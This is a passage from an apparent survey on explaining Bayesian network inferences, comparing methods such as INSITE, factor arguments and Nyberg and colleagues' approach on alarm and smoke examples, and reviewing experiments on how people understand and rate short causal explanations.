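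The method also tended to overstate the strength of arguments, and Sevilla and colleagues left explaining why to future work. One source of error is that the method treats unobserved causes as equally likely to be present or absent, though in the alarm example this understates the argument's strength. If only the alarm has sounded, the formula multiplies the odds of a burglary by 2.2, giving a probability of 20 percent instead of 53 percent.

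Computing time also limits the method. The number of single paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Sevilla and colleagues therefore combined at most two paths at first, then joined any pair of resulting arguments that still interacted. Allowing combinations of three or four paths took far longer but made no significant difference to the errors, which suggests that missed combinations were not the main cause of the errors. They recommend the method for networks of about 20 variables.

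### Credit that depends on the order of entry

A user who enters findings one at a time and watches the target's probability change may misjudge what each finding contributed. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, consider this one of the main difficulties users face. The table shows the problem for the alarm and the smoke, in percentage points added to or subtracted from the probability of the other cause.

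| | Alarm | Earthquake | Smoke | Flammable material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect entered first | +43 | −41 | +32 | +8 |
| Cause entered first | +2 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Each measured given the other | +2 | −41 | +40 | +8 |

The earthquake seems to make no difference to the probability of a burglary if the householder enters it before the alarm, but it makes a very large difference if they enter it afterwards. The final probability is 12 percent either way. Lacave and Díez had noted the same dependence on order in a graphical method by Madigan and colleagues, which lists the findings on a balance sheet according to how strongly they favour the target.

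Nyberg and colleagues measure each finding's contribution as if the user had entered it last. They subtract the target's posterior without that finding from its posterior with all the findings. This is INSITE's test of removing a finding, expressed in percentage points, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the findings arrived.

A drawback is that the contributions need not add up to the total change. In the alarm example they are +2 and −41, although the probability of a burglary rose by 2 points. For the smoke they add up to 48, although the probability of an ignition source rose by 40 points. If either of two findings would have been enough on its own, both contributions are close to zero, the case that INSITE misses.

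Nyberg and colleagues deal with this by describing interactions separately. When other findings substantially alter one finding's contribution, the explanation gives that finding's contribution without them, then describes how they change the situation, and then gives its contribution with them. The householder's explanation might read: "Without the alarm, the earthquake makes no difference to the probability of a burglary. But the alarm has sounded, and an earthquake could account for it. Given the alarm, the earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary by 41 points." If two test results each raise the probability of a disease from 10 percent to 80, the same pattern would show that either is strong evidence alone but adds only one point once the other is known.

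They also measure how much an arrow in the network contributes by comparing the effect of a finding with and without that arrow. One of their networks concerns an invented skin condition, Dermascare, which may come from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen. Finding out that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the condition by 28 points. The direct arrow from sunscreen to condition lowers it by 4 points, but sunscreen users are more likely to have been to the beach, which raises it by 32. An explanation that mentioned only the total would suggest that the sunscreen is harmful, when in this model it gives slight protection.

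The explanation is long because it describes every arrow along a path and gives a separate imagined scenario for each interaction. Nyberg and colleagues accept that both practices scale poorly to large networks. Four findings can form 6 pairs and twenty can form 190, not counting interactions among three or more. For their user tests, they wrote the explanations by hand from templates.

### What each method would print

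The next table paraphrases what each method would report about the alarm and the smoke when both findings are entered and every cause has a prior of 0.10. The entries were worked out from the published formulas, not produced by running the programs. The threshold for factor arguments is 0.5.

| Method | Alarm: burglary goes from 10 to 12 percent | Smoke: ignition source goes from 10 to 50 percent |
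|---|---|---|
| INSITE | The earthquake has the most influence and conflicts with the overall rise. The alarm has very little. | The smoke has the most influence. The flammable material adds a little support. |
| BANTER | The alarm alone gives 53 percent. All the findings give 12 percent. | The smoke alone gives 42 percent. All the findings give 50 percent. |
| Factor arguments | The alarm and the earthquake together make a burglary weakly more likely. | The smoke makes an ignition source strongly more likely. |
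| Nyberg and colleagues | The earthquake lowers the probability by 41 points, but would make no difference without the alarm. The alarm adds 2 points. | The smoke adds 40 points. The flammable material adds 8, but would make no difference without the smoke. |

Factor arguments treat the two examples differently. For the alarm, the gap between the separate and joint effects is 0.6 log-odds, just above the threshold, so the program mentions both findings. For the smoke, the gap is less than 0.1, so the program would treat the findings as independent. The flammable material has no effect by itself, so it would rank last with a strength of zero and probably be left out. Omitting it only changes the estimate from 50 percent to 48, but the reader would not learn that the material made an ignition source more likely, and could not correct someone who assumed the opposite. A threshold of 0.05 would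 keep both findings.

The factor argument for the alarm also seems to contradict the householder's sentence, but both are correct. The factor argument describes a rise in the probability of a burglary from the prior, and the householder's sentence describes a fall from the 53 percent that the alarm alone would give. The contrastive template would not make this clear. Its output would be roughly that an alarm usually means a burglary, but that with an earthquake "we can not be more certain" of one. A reader could take that to mean that the probability had stayed the same, when it had fallen by 41 points.

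## What people infer from a short causal explanation

Readers of a one-cause explanation have to fill in what the program left out. Experiments suggest that people infer well beyond what a short explanation states, but often don't draw the inferences they need. If they reliably drew the right ones, a one-cause explanation would do little harm. A householder who heard about the earthquake, for example, would work out that a burglary had become less likely, and roughly by how much.

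### The preference for one cause

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two others always caused one each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This may have been sensible, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two.

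To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the first disease, 610 had the second and 620 had the third. If the diseases are independent, having both the second and third is ten times as common as having the first, but 39 percent of students still chose the single disease. Most of the students could calculate a joint probability when a separate problem required it, and those who could were not significantly more likely to choose the pair, so an inability to do the arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason.

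Across all versions, the students' choices resembled those of someone who weighs the frequencies correctly but starts out believing that the one-cause explanation is about four times as likely as the other. Lombrozo puts this prior at 79 percent. The figure treats the share of students who chose an explanation as one person's degree of belief, so it describes individual students less well than the group.

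Accepting a simple explanation can also distort what people remember. Another 108 students watched slides showing which aliens tested positive for each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected about 7 percent of aliens. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the pair estimated on average that the single disease affected 8 percent, while students who chose the single disease estimated 19 percent. They overestimated how common a disease was only if they had chosen it, and only when it was an unlikely explanation. Lombrozo therefore thinks that the choice distorted the estimate, rather than the reverse.

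Telling students how many aliens had both of the other diseases largely removed their preference for the single-disease explanation. Without that number, 61 percent chose the single disease even though the pair was one and a half times as likely. When Lombrozo added that 73 aliens had both, only 17 percent did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without the extra number, left the share at 46 percent. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they know the probability of each cause but not of the combination.

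That is a problem for the smoke example, where flammable material alone and material with an ignition source each have a 21 percent probability given the smoke. If people judge the smoke as they judged the aliens, most will choose the material alone, and telling them how common each cause is won't be enough to change their minds.

In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) examined where the preference comes from. They gave 233 people similar stories about aliens and asked some to rate how probable each explanation was and others how satisfying it was. On a 100-point scale, the one-disease explanation scored 36 points higher than the two-disease one. People also estimated that the single disease was more common than the pair (33 percent against 23) and more likely to produce both symptoms (81 percent against 66). Adjusting for these estimates reduced the gap only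 to 27 points, so people favored the simple explanation more than their own estimates supported.

Another 233 people then received the first group's estimates as facts. The unexplained advantage of the simple explanation fell by about half for probability, to 13 points, but was still 24 points for satisfaction. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo infer that people use simplicity partly as a substitute for a difficult calculation and partly because they value it for other reasons. If so, a program that supplies the numbers will do more to correct its users' beliefs about which explanation is probable than to change which one they find satisfying.

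### When people want more causes

The preference does not hold everywhere. In the circuit that Pacer and colleagues used, slightly more people named two faults than one. People can also rate longer everyday explanations higher. Ninety people read answers to six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Each question had two answers that named different causes and a third that combined them. For all six questions, people rated the combined answer higher than the separate answers, and 75 of the 90 people preferred combined answers on average. Most of the combined answers named more causes than people had said a good answer should. They were also longer and more detailed, which may explain some of their appeal.

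Lombrozo's students had to decide which diseases the alien had, so each extra disease was another claim that could be false. The people reading about China, by contrast, only had to judge how good an answer was, and may have assumed that the causes in it were real. One answer cited a fall in the death rate, though the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The alien's disease was also certain to produce its symptoms, so a student who chose it had nothing left to explain. But few people would think that one cause makes a country's population growth inevitable.

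Someone who receives an explanation from a program is probably more like the people reading about China. They will tend to accept whatever causes they are given, and probably wouldn't object to a second one. But if one cause seems enough, as an earthquake does for an alarm, they may not notice that a second is missing.

### What the choice of cause reveals

People also draw conclusions from which cause a speaker names. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is good at only one of them. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, a listener will probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject. The guess relies on the pattern Woodward describes, in which people name the less common cause when an effect needs both causes, and the more common cause when either would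 have been enough.

Kirfel and colleagues tested whether listeners can use this pattern in reverse. People watched clips of two balls rolling towards barriers, one of which let a ball through 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Both balls got through, and a third ball then went through a gate. In one setup the third ball needed a push from both of the others, and in the other a push from either was enough. Another version replaced the balls with a motion detector and two office workers, one of whom had orders to stay away. The results were similar, and the figures below combine the two versions.

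In the first experiment, with 154 people, 89 percent named the less expected of two causes when the effect needed both, and 32 percent did when either was enough. They then judged whether a cause that someone else had named was the expected one, on a scale from 0 (certainly the expected cause) to 100 (certainly the unexpected cause). Their answers averaged 85 when the effect needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

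In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was unexpected and had to infer the setup. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (both were needed), they averaged 74 if Ben named the unexpected cause and 27 if he named the expected one. Bayes' rule shows what they should have answered. In this experiment, 87 percent of people themselves named the unexpected cause when both were needed, and 33 percent when either was enough. If the two setups are equally likely beforehand,

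$$P(\text{both needed}\mid\text{unexpected cause named})=\frac{0.87}{0.87+0.33}=0.73$$

which is very close to the average answer of 74. For the expected cause, the same calculation gives 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67), or 16 percent. Kirfel and colleagues give 27.5 percent here and conclude that people's answers match the calculation in both cases. But 27.5 percent is actually the probability that either cause was enough after Ben named the unexpected one. People therefore inferred too little when Ben named the expected cause, though they still moved in the right direction.

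These listeners had advantages that a householder lacks. They had passed checks on how the setup worked, which a quarter to a third of recruits failed. They knew that both causes had occurred, and they chose between only two possibilities. Kirfel and colleagues point out that a listener who knows neither how common a cause is nor how it combines with others can conclude at most that the named cause was either rare and necessary or common and sufficient.

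Naming one cause might still be useful to a listener who wants to change the outcome. They could act on that cause without learning how the causes combine, because in both cases it makes more difference than the other cause. When the third ball needs both pushes, it has an 80 percent chance of going through the gate if the unlikely ball is sure to get through, and no chance if the unlikely ball is stopped. Doing the same with the likely ball changes the chance only between 20 percent and zero. When either push is enough, the likely ball matters more.

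These inferences are reliable only if the speaker chooses causes as people do. Suppose the two setups are equally common and a listener always guesses the one that better fits the named cause. If the speaker follows the pattern in the second experiment, the listener will be right 77 percent of the time. If the speaker is a program that names whichever cause someone has entered as a finding, regardless of how the causes combine, the listener will be right only half the time but just as confident.

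The smoke example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose flammable material is common in a building and ignition sources are rare. A person would probably explain the smoke by naming a spark, and a listener would assume the spark had something to burn. A program that had only the material as a finding would name the material. A listener who thought the program chose causes as a person does would infer that the material was enough by itself and see no reason to look for an ignition source. In the model, however, finding the material makes an ignition source more likely.

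The householder could make the opposite mistake. If they think earthquakes are rarer than burglaries, "The earthquake set off the alarm" might suggest that the alarm needed both an earthquake and a burglary. The rest of the sentence, "so a burglary is less likely", rules this out, because if the alarm had needed both, a burglary would have become more likely.

### How well people explain away unaided

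If the program gives only the first half of that sentence, the householder has to work out the second half. Cruz and colleagues tested 37 people on a similar problem about three kinds of mosquito that transmit a fever. Each kind had a 70 percent chance of having bitten a given person, and their bites caused the fever 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. People had to decide whether learning of one bite made another bite more likely, less likely or neither.

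When the person definitely had the fever, learning that one mosquito had bitten should have made another bite less likely under a noisy-OR. Only 35 percent of people answered this way, about as many as would by guessing, and most of the others answered that nothing had changed. When people instead learned that one mosquito had not bitten, 66 percent correctly answered that another bite had become more likely.

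Cruz and colleagues suggest that the first change may have been too small for people to care about. The correct fall was only about 4 percentage points (for example, from 75 to 71 percent for the second mosquito), whereas the correct rise averaged 16. If so, people should do better with the alarm, where the probability of a burglary falls from 53 to 12 percent.

They also suggest that people may have assumed that the bites reinforced each other. The story did not rule this out, and it would make explaining away weaker. The clearest test is to ask about a person who certainly does not have the fever. Under a noisy-OR, learning of one bite then does not change the probability of another, but if bites reinforce each other, it makes another less likely. Half the answers were "no change" and 42 percent were "less likely", which gives the idea some support. But reinforcement also implies that learning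 that one mosquito had not bitten should make another bite more likely, and only 24 percent of answers agreed. The evidence that people assumed reinforcement is therefore weak.

The ratios Cruz and colleagues report also imply something more worrying about the people who got the first question right. The table shows how often people answered "less likely" after learning of a bite, when the rash is a common but not certain sign of the fever.

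| What people knew about the fever | Correct answer under a noisy-OR | Answered "less likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Fever certain | less likely | 35% |
| Rash present | less likely | 38% |
| No fever | no change | 42% |
| No rash | more likely | 54% |

People gave this answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so some people who seemed to explain away may have been following a cruder rule, such as that one bite is always evidence against another. Cruz and colleagues think the last result may have occurred because it is hard to reason about evidence against negative evidence.

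### Rare causes, larger networks and the reasons for the shortfall

*Explaining away* (Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado, 2018) used a story that leaves less room for such misunderstandings. Machines toss coins in separate rooms, and a light bulb turns on if at least one of the coins connected to it lands heads. Some of the 197 participants had two coins and one bulb. Others had three coins and two bulbs, with the middle coin connected to both. Participants who knew that the first bulb was on then learned that the first coin had landed heads, which makes it less likely that the second coin did too. The table compares how far their estimates of that probability should have fallen with how far they fell.

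| Network | Chance of heads | Correct fall | Average fall | Never changed their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, one bulb | 50% each | 17 points | none (rose by 1) | 76% |
| Two coins, one bulb | 20% and 10% | 26 points | 11 points | 38% |
| Three coins, two bulbs | 50% each | 17 points | 6 points | 49% |
| Three coins, two bulbs | 10%, 20% and 10% | 51 points | 6 points | 32% |

Most people in every group failed to answer all three questions about the direction of change correctly. The group with two coins and rare heads did best, with 26 percent getting all three right. In the other groups, between 2 and 6 percent did, about as many as would by guessing. Making heads rarer helped in the small network but hardly at all in the larger one. About half the people in the two groups with rare heads also misreported the probabilities they had just read, often by confusing heads with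 tails, so misreading may explain some of their wrong answers.

People underestimated the probability even when the answer was certain. If the bulb is on and the first coin landed tails, the second must have landed heads, but the average estimates ranged from 67 to 83 percent. The householder faces much the same problem after learning that there was no earthquake, because a burglary is then certain.

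These results count against some of the explanations for the mosquito experiment. The correct changes were too large to ignore. One coin was already certain to turn on the bulb, so a second could not reinforce it. At least 81 percent of each group also correctly answered that the coins were independent, so people had probably not imagined a hidden link between them. Cruz and colleagues mention another proposal, that some people treat causal links as mere associations. On this proposal, the presence of one thing makes everything connected to it seem more likely, so a listener who reasoned this way would think a burglary more likely after hearing about the earthquake.

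Liefgreen and colleagues favour a different account, in which many people treat a probability as a propensity, a fixed tendency of the coin itself. A light bulb can't change how a coin tends to land, so these people would see nothing to update, which would explain why so many never changed their estimates. Liefgreen and colleagues add that people did fairly well in an earlier experiment by Morris and Larrick, where participants treated probabilities as degrees of belief.

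Some people may instead use a diagnostic split (Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado, 2020, *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*), dividing 100 percent among the possible causes according to how common each one is. With two coins that each have a 50 percent chance of heads, the split gives each coin 50 percent, the same as the prior. Someone using it would appear never to have changed their estimate, so the 76 percent figure for that group could reflect either habit.

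Tešić calculates that splitting the probability evenly between the causes comes closest to the correct answer when causes are rare, and that the propensity reading comes closest when they are common. In the alarm example, each cause has a prior of 10 percent. After the alarm, someone who splits would put the probability of a burglary at 50 percent, very close to the correct 53, while someone who thinks in propensities would leave it at 10 percent. Once the earthquake was known, the person who thinks in propensities would be almost right, because the correct figure is then 12 percent. But they would probably be puzzled to hear that a burglary had become "less likely", because they had never thought it more likely.

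People may do better when the story is familiar and gives no probabilities, as most did with Harry's sneezing. They knew from experience how colds, cats and allergies work, but few users of a specialist network will know its subject that well.

### What a program can leave to the listener

A program can safely omit background conditions that everyone knows about, such as the need for something to burn. It should state how one cause affects another, because most people in these experiments could not work this out even with all the probabilities in front of them. "So a burglary is less likely" is therefore worth including in the householder's explanation, provided the program has checked the direction against its table. The equivalent for the smoke is "which makes an ignition source more likely".

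When there is a serious possibility that two causes occurred together, Lombrozo's last experiment suggests also giving the probability of the combination. An explanation of the smoke could add that material with an ignition source is as probable as material alone. Users might still find the shorter version more satisfying, but they would have the figure that people seem least able to work out for themselves.

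## Whether users are satisfied with short explanations, and what that shows

If users are happy with "The earthquake set off the alarm, so a burglary is less likely", a designer may see little reason to add anything. The case for leaving it alone runs roughly as follows:

1. Users with very different knowledge of probability find such explanations satisfactory.
2. Explanations exist to serve their users.
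3. An explanation that satisfies its users has served them.
4. What it leaves out is therefore tolerable.

Sember and Zukerman came closest to this argument when they remarked that short explanations seemed to satisfy their users. That is the first premise, but they did not conclude that satisfaction excuses omissions, and neither did the researchers who later tested explanations on users. Several of those researchers, however, evaluated explanations only by asking people to rate them, and such ratings are little evidence of an explanation's value without something like the third premise.

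That premise is easy to miss because "serve" is vague. An explanation could serve a householder by calming them down or by helping them decide whether to call the police. Satisfaction is good evidence that the explanation has calmed them down.

### How satisfied users are

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, recruited 124 people online, most of whom had little experience of Bayesian networks. The participants learned the basics, took a five-question quiz, and each saw one prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. In one scenario, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These findings raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. The explanation used factor arguments to describe two paths from the findings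 to the damage.

Most of the 88 people whose answers were counted agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction, and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues had removed another 25 people for getting more than one quiz question wrong, eight for finishing too quickly, and three for meaningless or AI-written answers. The quiz was meant to be easy, so the results leave out the people most likely to struggle with an explanation, who matter most to a claim about users with very different knowledge.

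Most participants had also rated the prediction as clear and generally justified before they saw any explanation. It is hard to tell how much the explanation added, because participants rated different statements before and after seeing it, and no group saw a worse explanation for comparison.

The training did not cover explaining away, which Babakov and colleagues thought might be too difficult for the general public and arguably less important than reasoning from effects to causes, but they chose accident scenarios that involved it. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues mention that explaining away makes reasoning with these networks counter-intuitive, so it seems a poor choice to leave out. Nobody tested whether participants understood it, or anything else, after reading the explanation.

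Some participants noticed omissions, asking why a factor such as medical cost was missing from one of the paths and how the program had decided which factors to group together. Several also noticed that the words did not match the numbers. In the accident scenario, the text for one of the two paths ended with severe damage becoming "weakly" more likely. On the method's scale, "weakly" means the odds grew by at most about 65 percent, but the network's odds of severe damage had grown more than eightfold. The text described only that path's contribution, while the diagram showed the effect of all the findings. Babakov and colleagues concede that this can mislead, but the ratings were still high.

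An earlier test by Sevilla and colleagues did compare explanations. They asked 25 professional contacts, mostly in computer science and engineering, to rate three kinds of text about the Asia network, and dropped four who had rushed or misunderstood the task. The first text stated only how the target's probability had changed, the second sorted the important evidence by whether it supported the change, and the third used factor arguments. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the last column shows how often people chose each text as the one that best helped them understand the reasoning.

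| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped understanding | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability only | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Sorted evidence | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

The shortest text was about as easy to follow as the factor arguments, but people felt they understood less from it. Some found the factor arguments too detailed, though others valued the detail. The sorted evidence did badly, partly because some readers couldn't see why certain findings were disregarded.

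These results give the first premise only limited support. People liked explanations that described several findings and the steps between them, and they gave a lower rating to a text with unexplained omissions. Neither study tested an explanation as short as the householder's sentence.

### What people write when they choose for themselves

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain diagrams of three small networks in their own words. Other people then rated these explanations from 1 to 7 for clarity and informativeness. For the burglary alarm network, "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" received a median of 7 on both scales.

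That sentence is short and names both causes. But it describes the network, not the inference, so it doesn't mention that confirming one cause makes the other less likely. The word "or" also suggests that either cause is enough, which is right for the alarm. "The smoke comes from flammable material or an ignition source" would probably sound just as clear, but it would describe the smoke example poorly. The raters judged how clear and relevant each text was, not whether it matched a table of probabilities.

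Clarity and informativeness usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, but not always. "The grass is getting wet" scored 7 for clarity and 1.5 for informativeness. A longer text about the same network described how cloud affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and how either can wet the grass. It scored 7 for informativeness but only 3 for clarity. A designer who asked users only about clarity would choose the less informative of the two.

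Users also disagree about what is satisfactory, and an average rating can hide this. Clinciu and colleagues found that one person might rate a text very clear and another very unclear, so they discarded texts on which opinion was almost evenly split. Even then, agreement between raters was only 0.32 for clarity and 0.38 for informativeness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They cite earlier research in which people preferred short explanations with just enough detail to be useful, and another study in which expert users wanted every possible reason, stated as briefly as possible.

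Experts write rather different explanations from the householder's. Tešić gave three specialists in Bayesian networks four networks of 4 to 18 variables and asked how certain findings changed a target's probability, and why. In their 83 answers, the specialists usually agreed with one another, relied heavily on causes, and often singled out the most probable cause, but they also described how it competed with the others.

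One question described wet grass next to a wet wall. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wetted the grass, but the sprinkler was much more likely to have wetted the wall. One expert explained that the wet grass raised the probability of rain from 20 to 32 percent, but the wet wall was such strong evidence for the sprinkler that the probability of rain then fell to 11 percent. This answer gives the baseline that the householder's sentence leaves unclear. Another expert used no numbers, explaining that rain became less likely because, although both rain and the sprinkler could wet the grass, a wet wall was more likely with the sprinkler on.

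When variables interacted, the experts explained the result by considering what further findings would change. In one network, which behaves like the landing light, a variable *C* has a probability of 75 percent if *A* and *B* are both true or both false, and 25 percent if they differ. Learning that *A* is true leaves the probability of *C* at 50 percent. One expert explained that *C* would be more likely if *B* were true and less likely if *B* were false, and that these possibilities cancel out when *B* is unknown. A reader could use this explanation to work out the effect of learning *B*, but could not do so from "*A* makes no difference".

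Three experts are too few to establish a standard, and nobody tested their explanations on other people. Still, their explanations weaken the practical case for leaving interactions out, since the experts often described one in a single sentence. The extra length becomes a serious problem only when a network has many interactions.

### Whether users understand more

Nyberg and colleagues measured comprehension directly. They taught people about Bayesian networks, and those who answered at least half the tutorial questions correctly could continue to the main test. 124 people completed it. Each person saw two networks with a verbal explanation, a visual one, both, or neither. The explanations covered each finding's contribution and its interactions with the others.

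The next table compares the odds of a correct answer with the odds for people who had no explanation. "Findings" questions were about how much a finding contributed, "common effects" questions about how competing causes interacted, and "paths" questions about how a finding affected the target through particular arrows. The last row gives the average score, out of 100, on a standard usability questionnaire.

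| | Neither | Verbal | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Common effects | 1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Paths | 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Usability | 50 | 58 | 59 | 60 |

The improvement was large for common effects. Someone with a 40 percent chance of answering correctly without an explanation would have a 64 percent chance with the visual explanation and a 78 percent chance with both. In the experiments with coins and mosquitoes, people mostly got this kind of question wrong when they had to work out the answer themselves.

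However, the explanations contained many of the answers. In one network, either the skin condition Dermascare or a genetic mutation could cause peeling skin. One question asked how much persistent peeling would raise the probability of Dermascare if nobody knew about the mutation. The verbal explanation described this situation and used the words "greatly increases", which was the correct option. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that users could take answers quite directly from the verbal explanations. The results therefore show that readers can find and use a description of an interaction, but not that they learned to reason about interactions.

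Three other questions required a further inference. For example, people had to predict how the probability of Dermascare would change if they learned that someone had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. The ice cream is evidence of a beach visit, and a beach visit makes Dermascare more likely. The explanation described the second step, but people had to supply the first from the background story. None of the explanations detectably improved answers to these questions, though three questions may be too few to detect a small improvement.

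The householder would face a similar problem on learning that there had been no earthquake after all. The original sentence doesn't cover this case, and a longer explanation might not help unless it did. If users are likely to need the answer to a particular "what if" question, the program should probably include that answer in the explanation.

Suermondt and Cooper came closer to a real decision. They gave 13 people, six trainee anaesthetists and seven medical students, ten short cases from surgery. Each person diagnosed a case, consulted a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, and then diagnosed it again. For half the cases they could also use INSITE to explain the network's conclusion. This gave 65 diagnoses with explanations and 65 without. (One set of ratings is missing from the cases without explanations.)

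| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident in what to do | 19 | 31 |
| Rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |
| Said the model failed to capture the essence of the case | 14 | 24 |

Explanations seem to have prevented mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reported significance level of 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.06. Both tests treat the 130 diagnoses as independent, even though they came from only 13 people.

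The study also included only cases that the network diagnosed correctly, so anyone who trusted the program more would have made fewer mistakes, whether or not they understood its reasoning. Suermondt and Cooper recognised this and asked whether explanations would expose misleading advice or create false confidence in it. They could not answer that from their experiment, but it is the important question for a householder whose program has the wrong figure for earthquakes.

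People made fewer new mistakes with explanations but did not rate the advice as more helpful. They were also more inclined to call the model too simple, though this difference could easily have been due to chance. If the difference was real, a good explanation can make users less satisfied with a program by showing them its limits, and a designer trying to maximise satisfaction might remove the part that shows those limits.

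### Satisfaction without understanding

Satisfaction has some value as evidence. In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, usability scores correlated with marks at 0.41, although participants did not know their marks. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen users will also have the higher mark about 63 percent of the time. The explanations appeared to raise usability scores only by raising marks, as a defender of the third premise would hope.

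Usability scores barely differed between the explanations. On questions about findings, people given both explanations had more than twice the odds of answering correctly as people given only the visual one, yet the two groups' average usability scores were 60 and 59. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points in usability. Still, a designer deciding whether to give users both explanations or only the visual one would have learned much more from how accurately people answered than from their usability scores.

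Other results suggest that people can feel they understand a Bayesian network when they don't. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people, eight of whom had never heard of Bayesian networks, to interpret a fictional murder case. The participants saw the network and four explanations of it: a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, a table with three levels of detail, and a description in words of the most probable explanation.

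Eleven people said that the plain network gave the most insight, ahead of every explanation. The scenarios left people with the fewest doubts. Twelve people reached a conclusion from the scenarios without any doubts, while thirteen could reach no conclusion from the table. But the scenarios had an advantage, because their inventors had designed the murder case to demonstrate them. Having no doubts is also not necessarily a good sign, because a reader with no doubts has misunderstood the evidence if it leaves a serious chance that the suspect is innocent.

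Butz and colleagues say clearly that they measured only whether people thought they understood. A fuller version of the study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also says it studied perceived understanding. Nyberg and colleagues nevertheless list it as a study that measured comprehension. But Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, explains that the aim was to measure whether users said they understood, regardless of whether they did.

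The plain network was popular, but Nyberg and colleagues found that people who had only the network did worst on all three kinds of question that the explanations addressed. The two studies used different people and different networks, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that someone can find a diagram insightful and be unable to say how one finding affects another.

Satisfaction may also come from trust in whoever is explaining. In one of Tešić's experiments, people were more confident in a claim when it came with an explanation, and a statistical analysis attributed the whole effect to how reliable the explainer seemed. The analysis cannot rule out that people instead judged the explainer reliable because they found the claim convincing. If the analysis is right, a program could gain its users' confidence with almost any explanation, and their confidence would not show that they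 had checked its reasoning.

More fundamentally, satisfaction cannot establish that an omission is harmless. The alarm with six possible causes gets the same explanation as the alarm with two, so householders who know nothing else about their alarms should be equally satisfied in both cases. But if there turned out to have been no earthquake, only those with the two-cause alarm could safely conclude that there had been a burglary.

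Users can detect a harmful omission only if they already know something about the subject. They might well object to the false explanation of the smoke, but probably not to a similar explanation involving two unfamiliar enzymes. The people who most need an explanation are therefore generally unable to notice such an omission.

The argument from satisfaction may still hold for a householder who is only curious about the noise. It fails when the householder has to do something with the conclusion, such as decide whether to check the back door or whether the program has made a mistake.

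### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave one group a one-cause explanation and another group the same explanation with the interaction added. Suermondt and Cooper compared explanations with no explanation, as did Nyberg and colleagues, and the other comparisons recorded only people's opinions. So there is good evidence that people can use a description of an interaction, but no direct measurement of what they lose when a program omits it.

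In the experiment, participants would read about two networks with the same graph and unfamiliar variables, one with the alarm's table and the other with the smoke's. Half would get an explanation that named one cause, and half would get the same explanation with a clause about how that cause affected the other cause. Everyone would rate the explanation and then predict how the probability of the other cause would change if the named cause turned out to be absent. It should rise in the alarm network and fall in the smoke network.

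If both groups were equally satisfied but the first group more often predicted that the probability of smoke would rise, satisfaction would not have revealed a harmful omission. If their predictions were equally good, the extra clause would be unnecessary, at least for this question. About 42 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 30 to 60 percent in correct answers. Some of the networks should also contain a deliberate error, to distinguish people who understood the explanation from people who merely believed it.

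## How to judge whether a shortened explanation is faithful enough

Designers cannot rely on users to notice a harmful omission, but anyone with the network can check an explanation against it. An explanation can go wrong by stating something false or by leaving out something true, so the check needs to cover both.

### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these faults with two terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). The householder's sentence about the earthquake is sound but very incomplete. The matching sentence about the smoke is both incomplete and unsound, because finding flammable material makes an ignition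 source more likely.

They studied both properties with 17 people who had no background in computer science. Each person listened to songs that a music recommender had picked for them, read explanations, and said why they thought the recommender had picked each song. The recommender combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. One group received a full description of the system and saw some of the actual trees. Another received the same description but saw a test of one feature instead of the trees. This test resembled a one-cause explanation because it used a single feature to imitate the recommender's choices, although the recommender did not make them that way. The other two groups received less complete descriptions.

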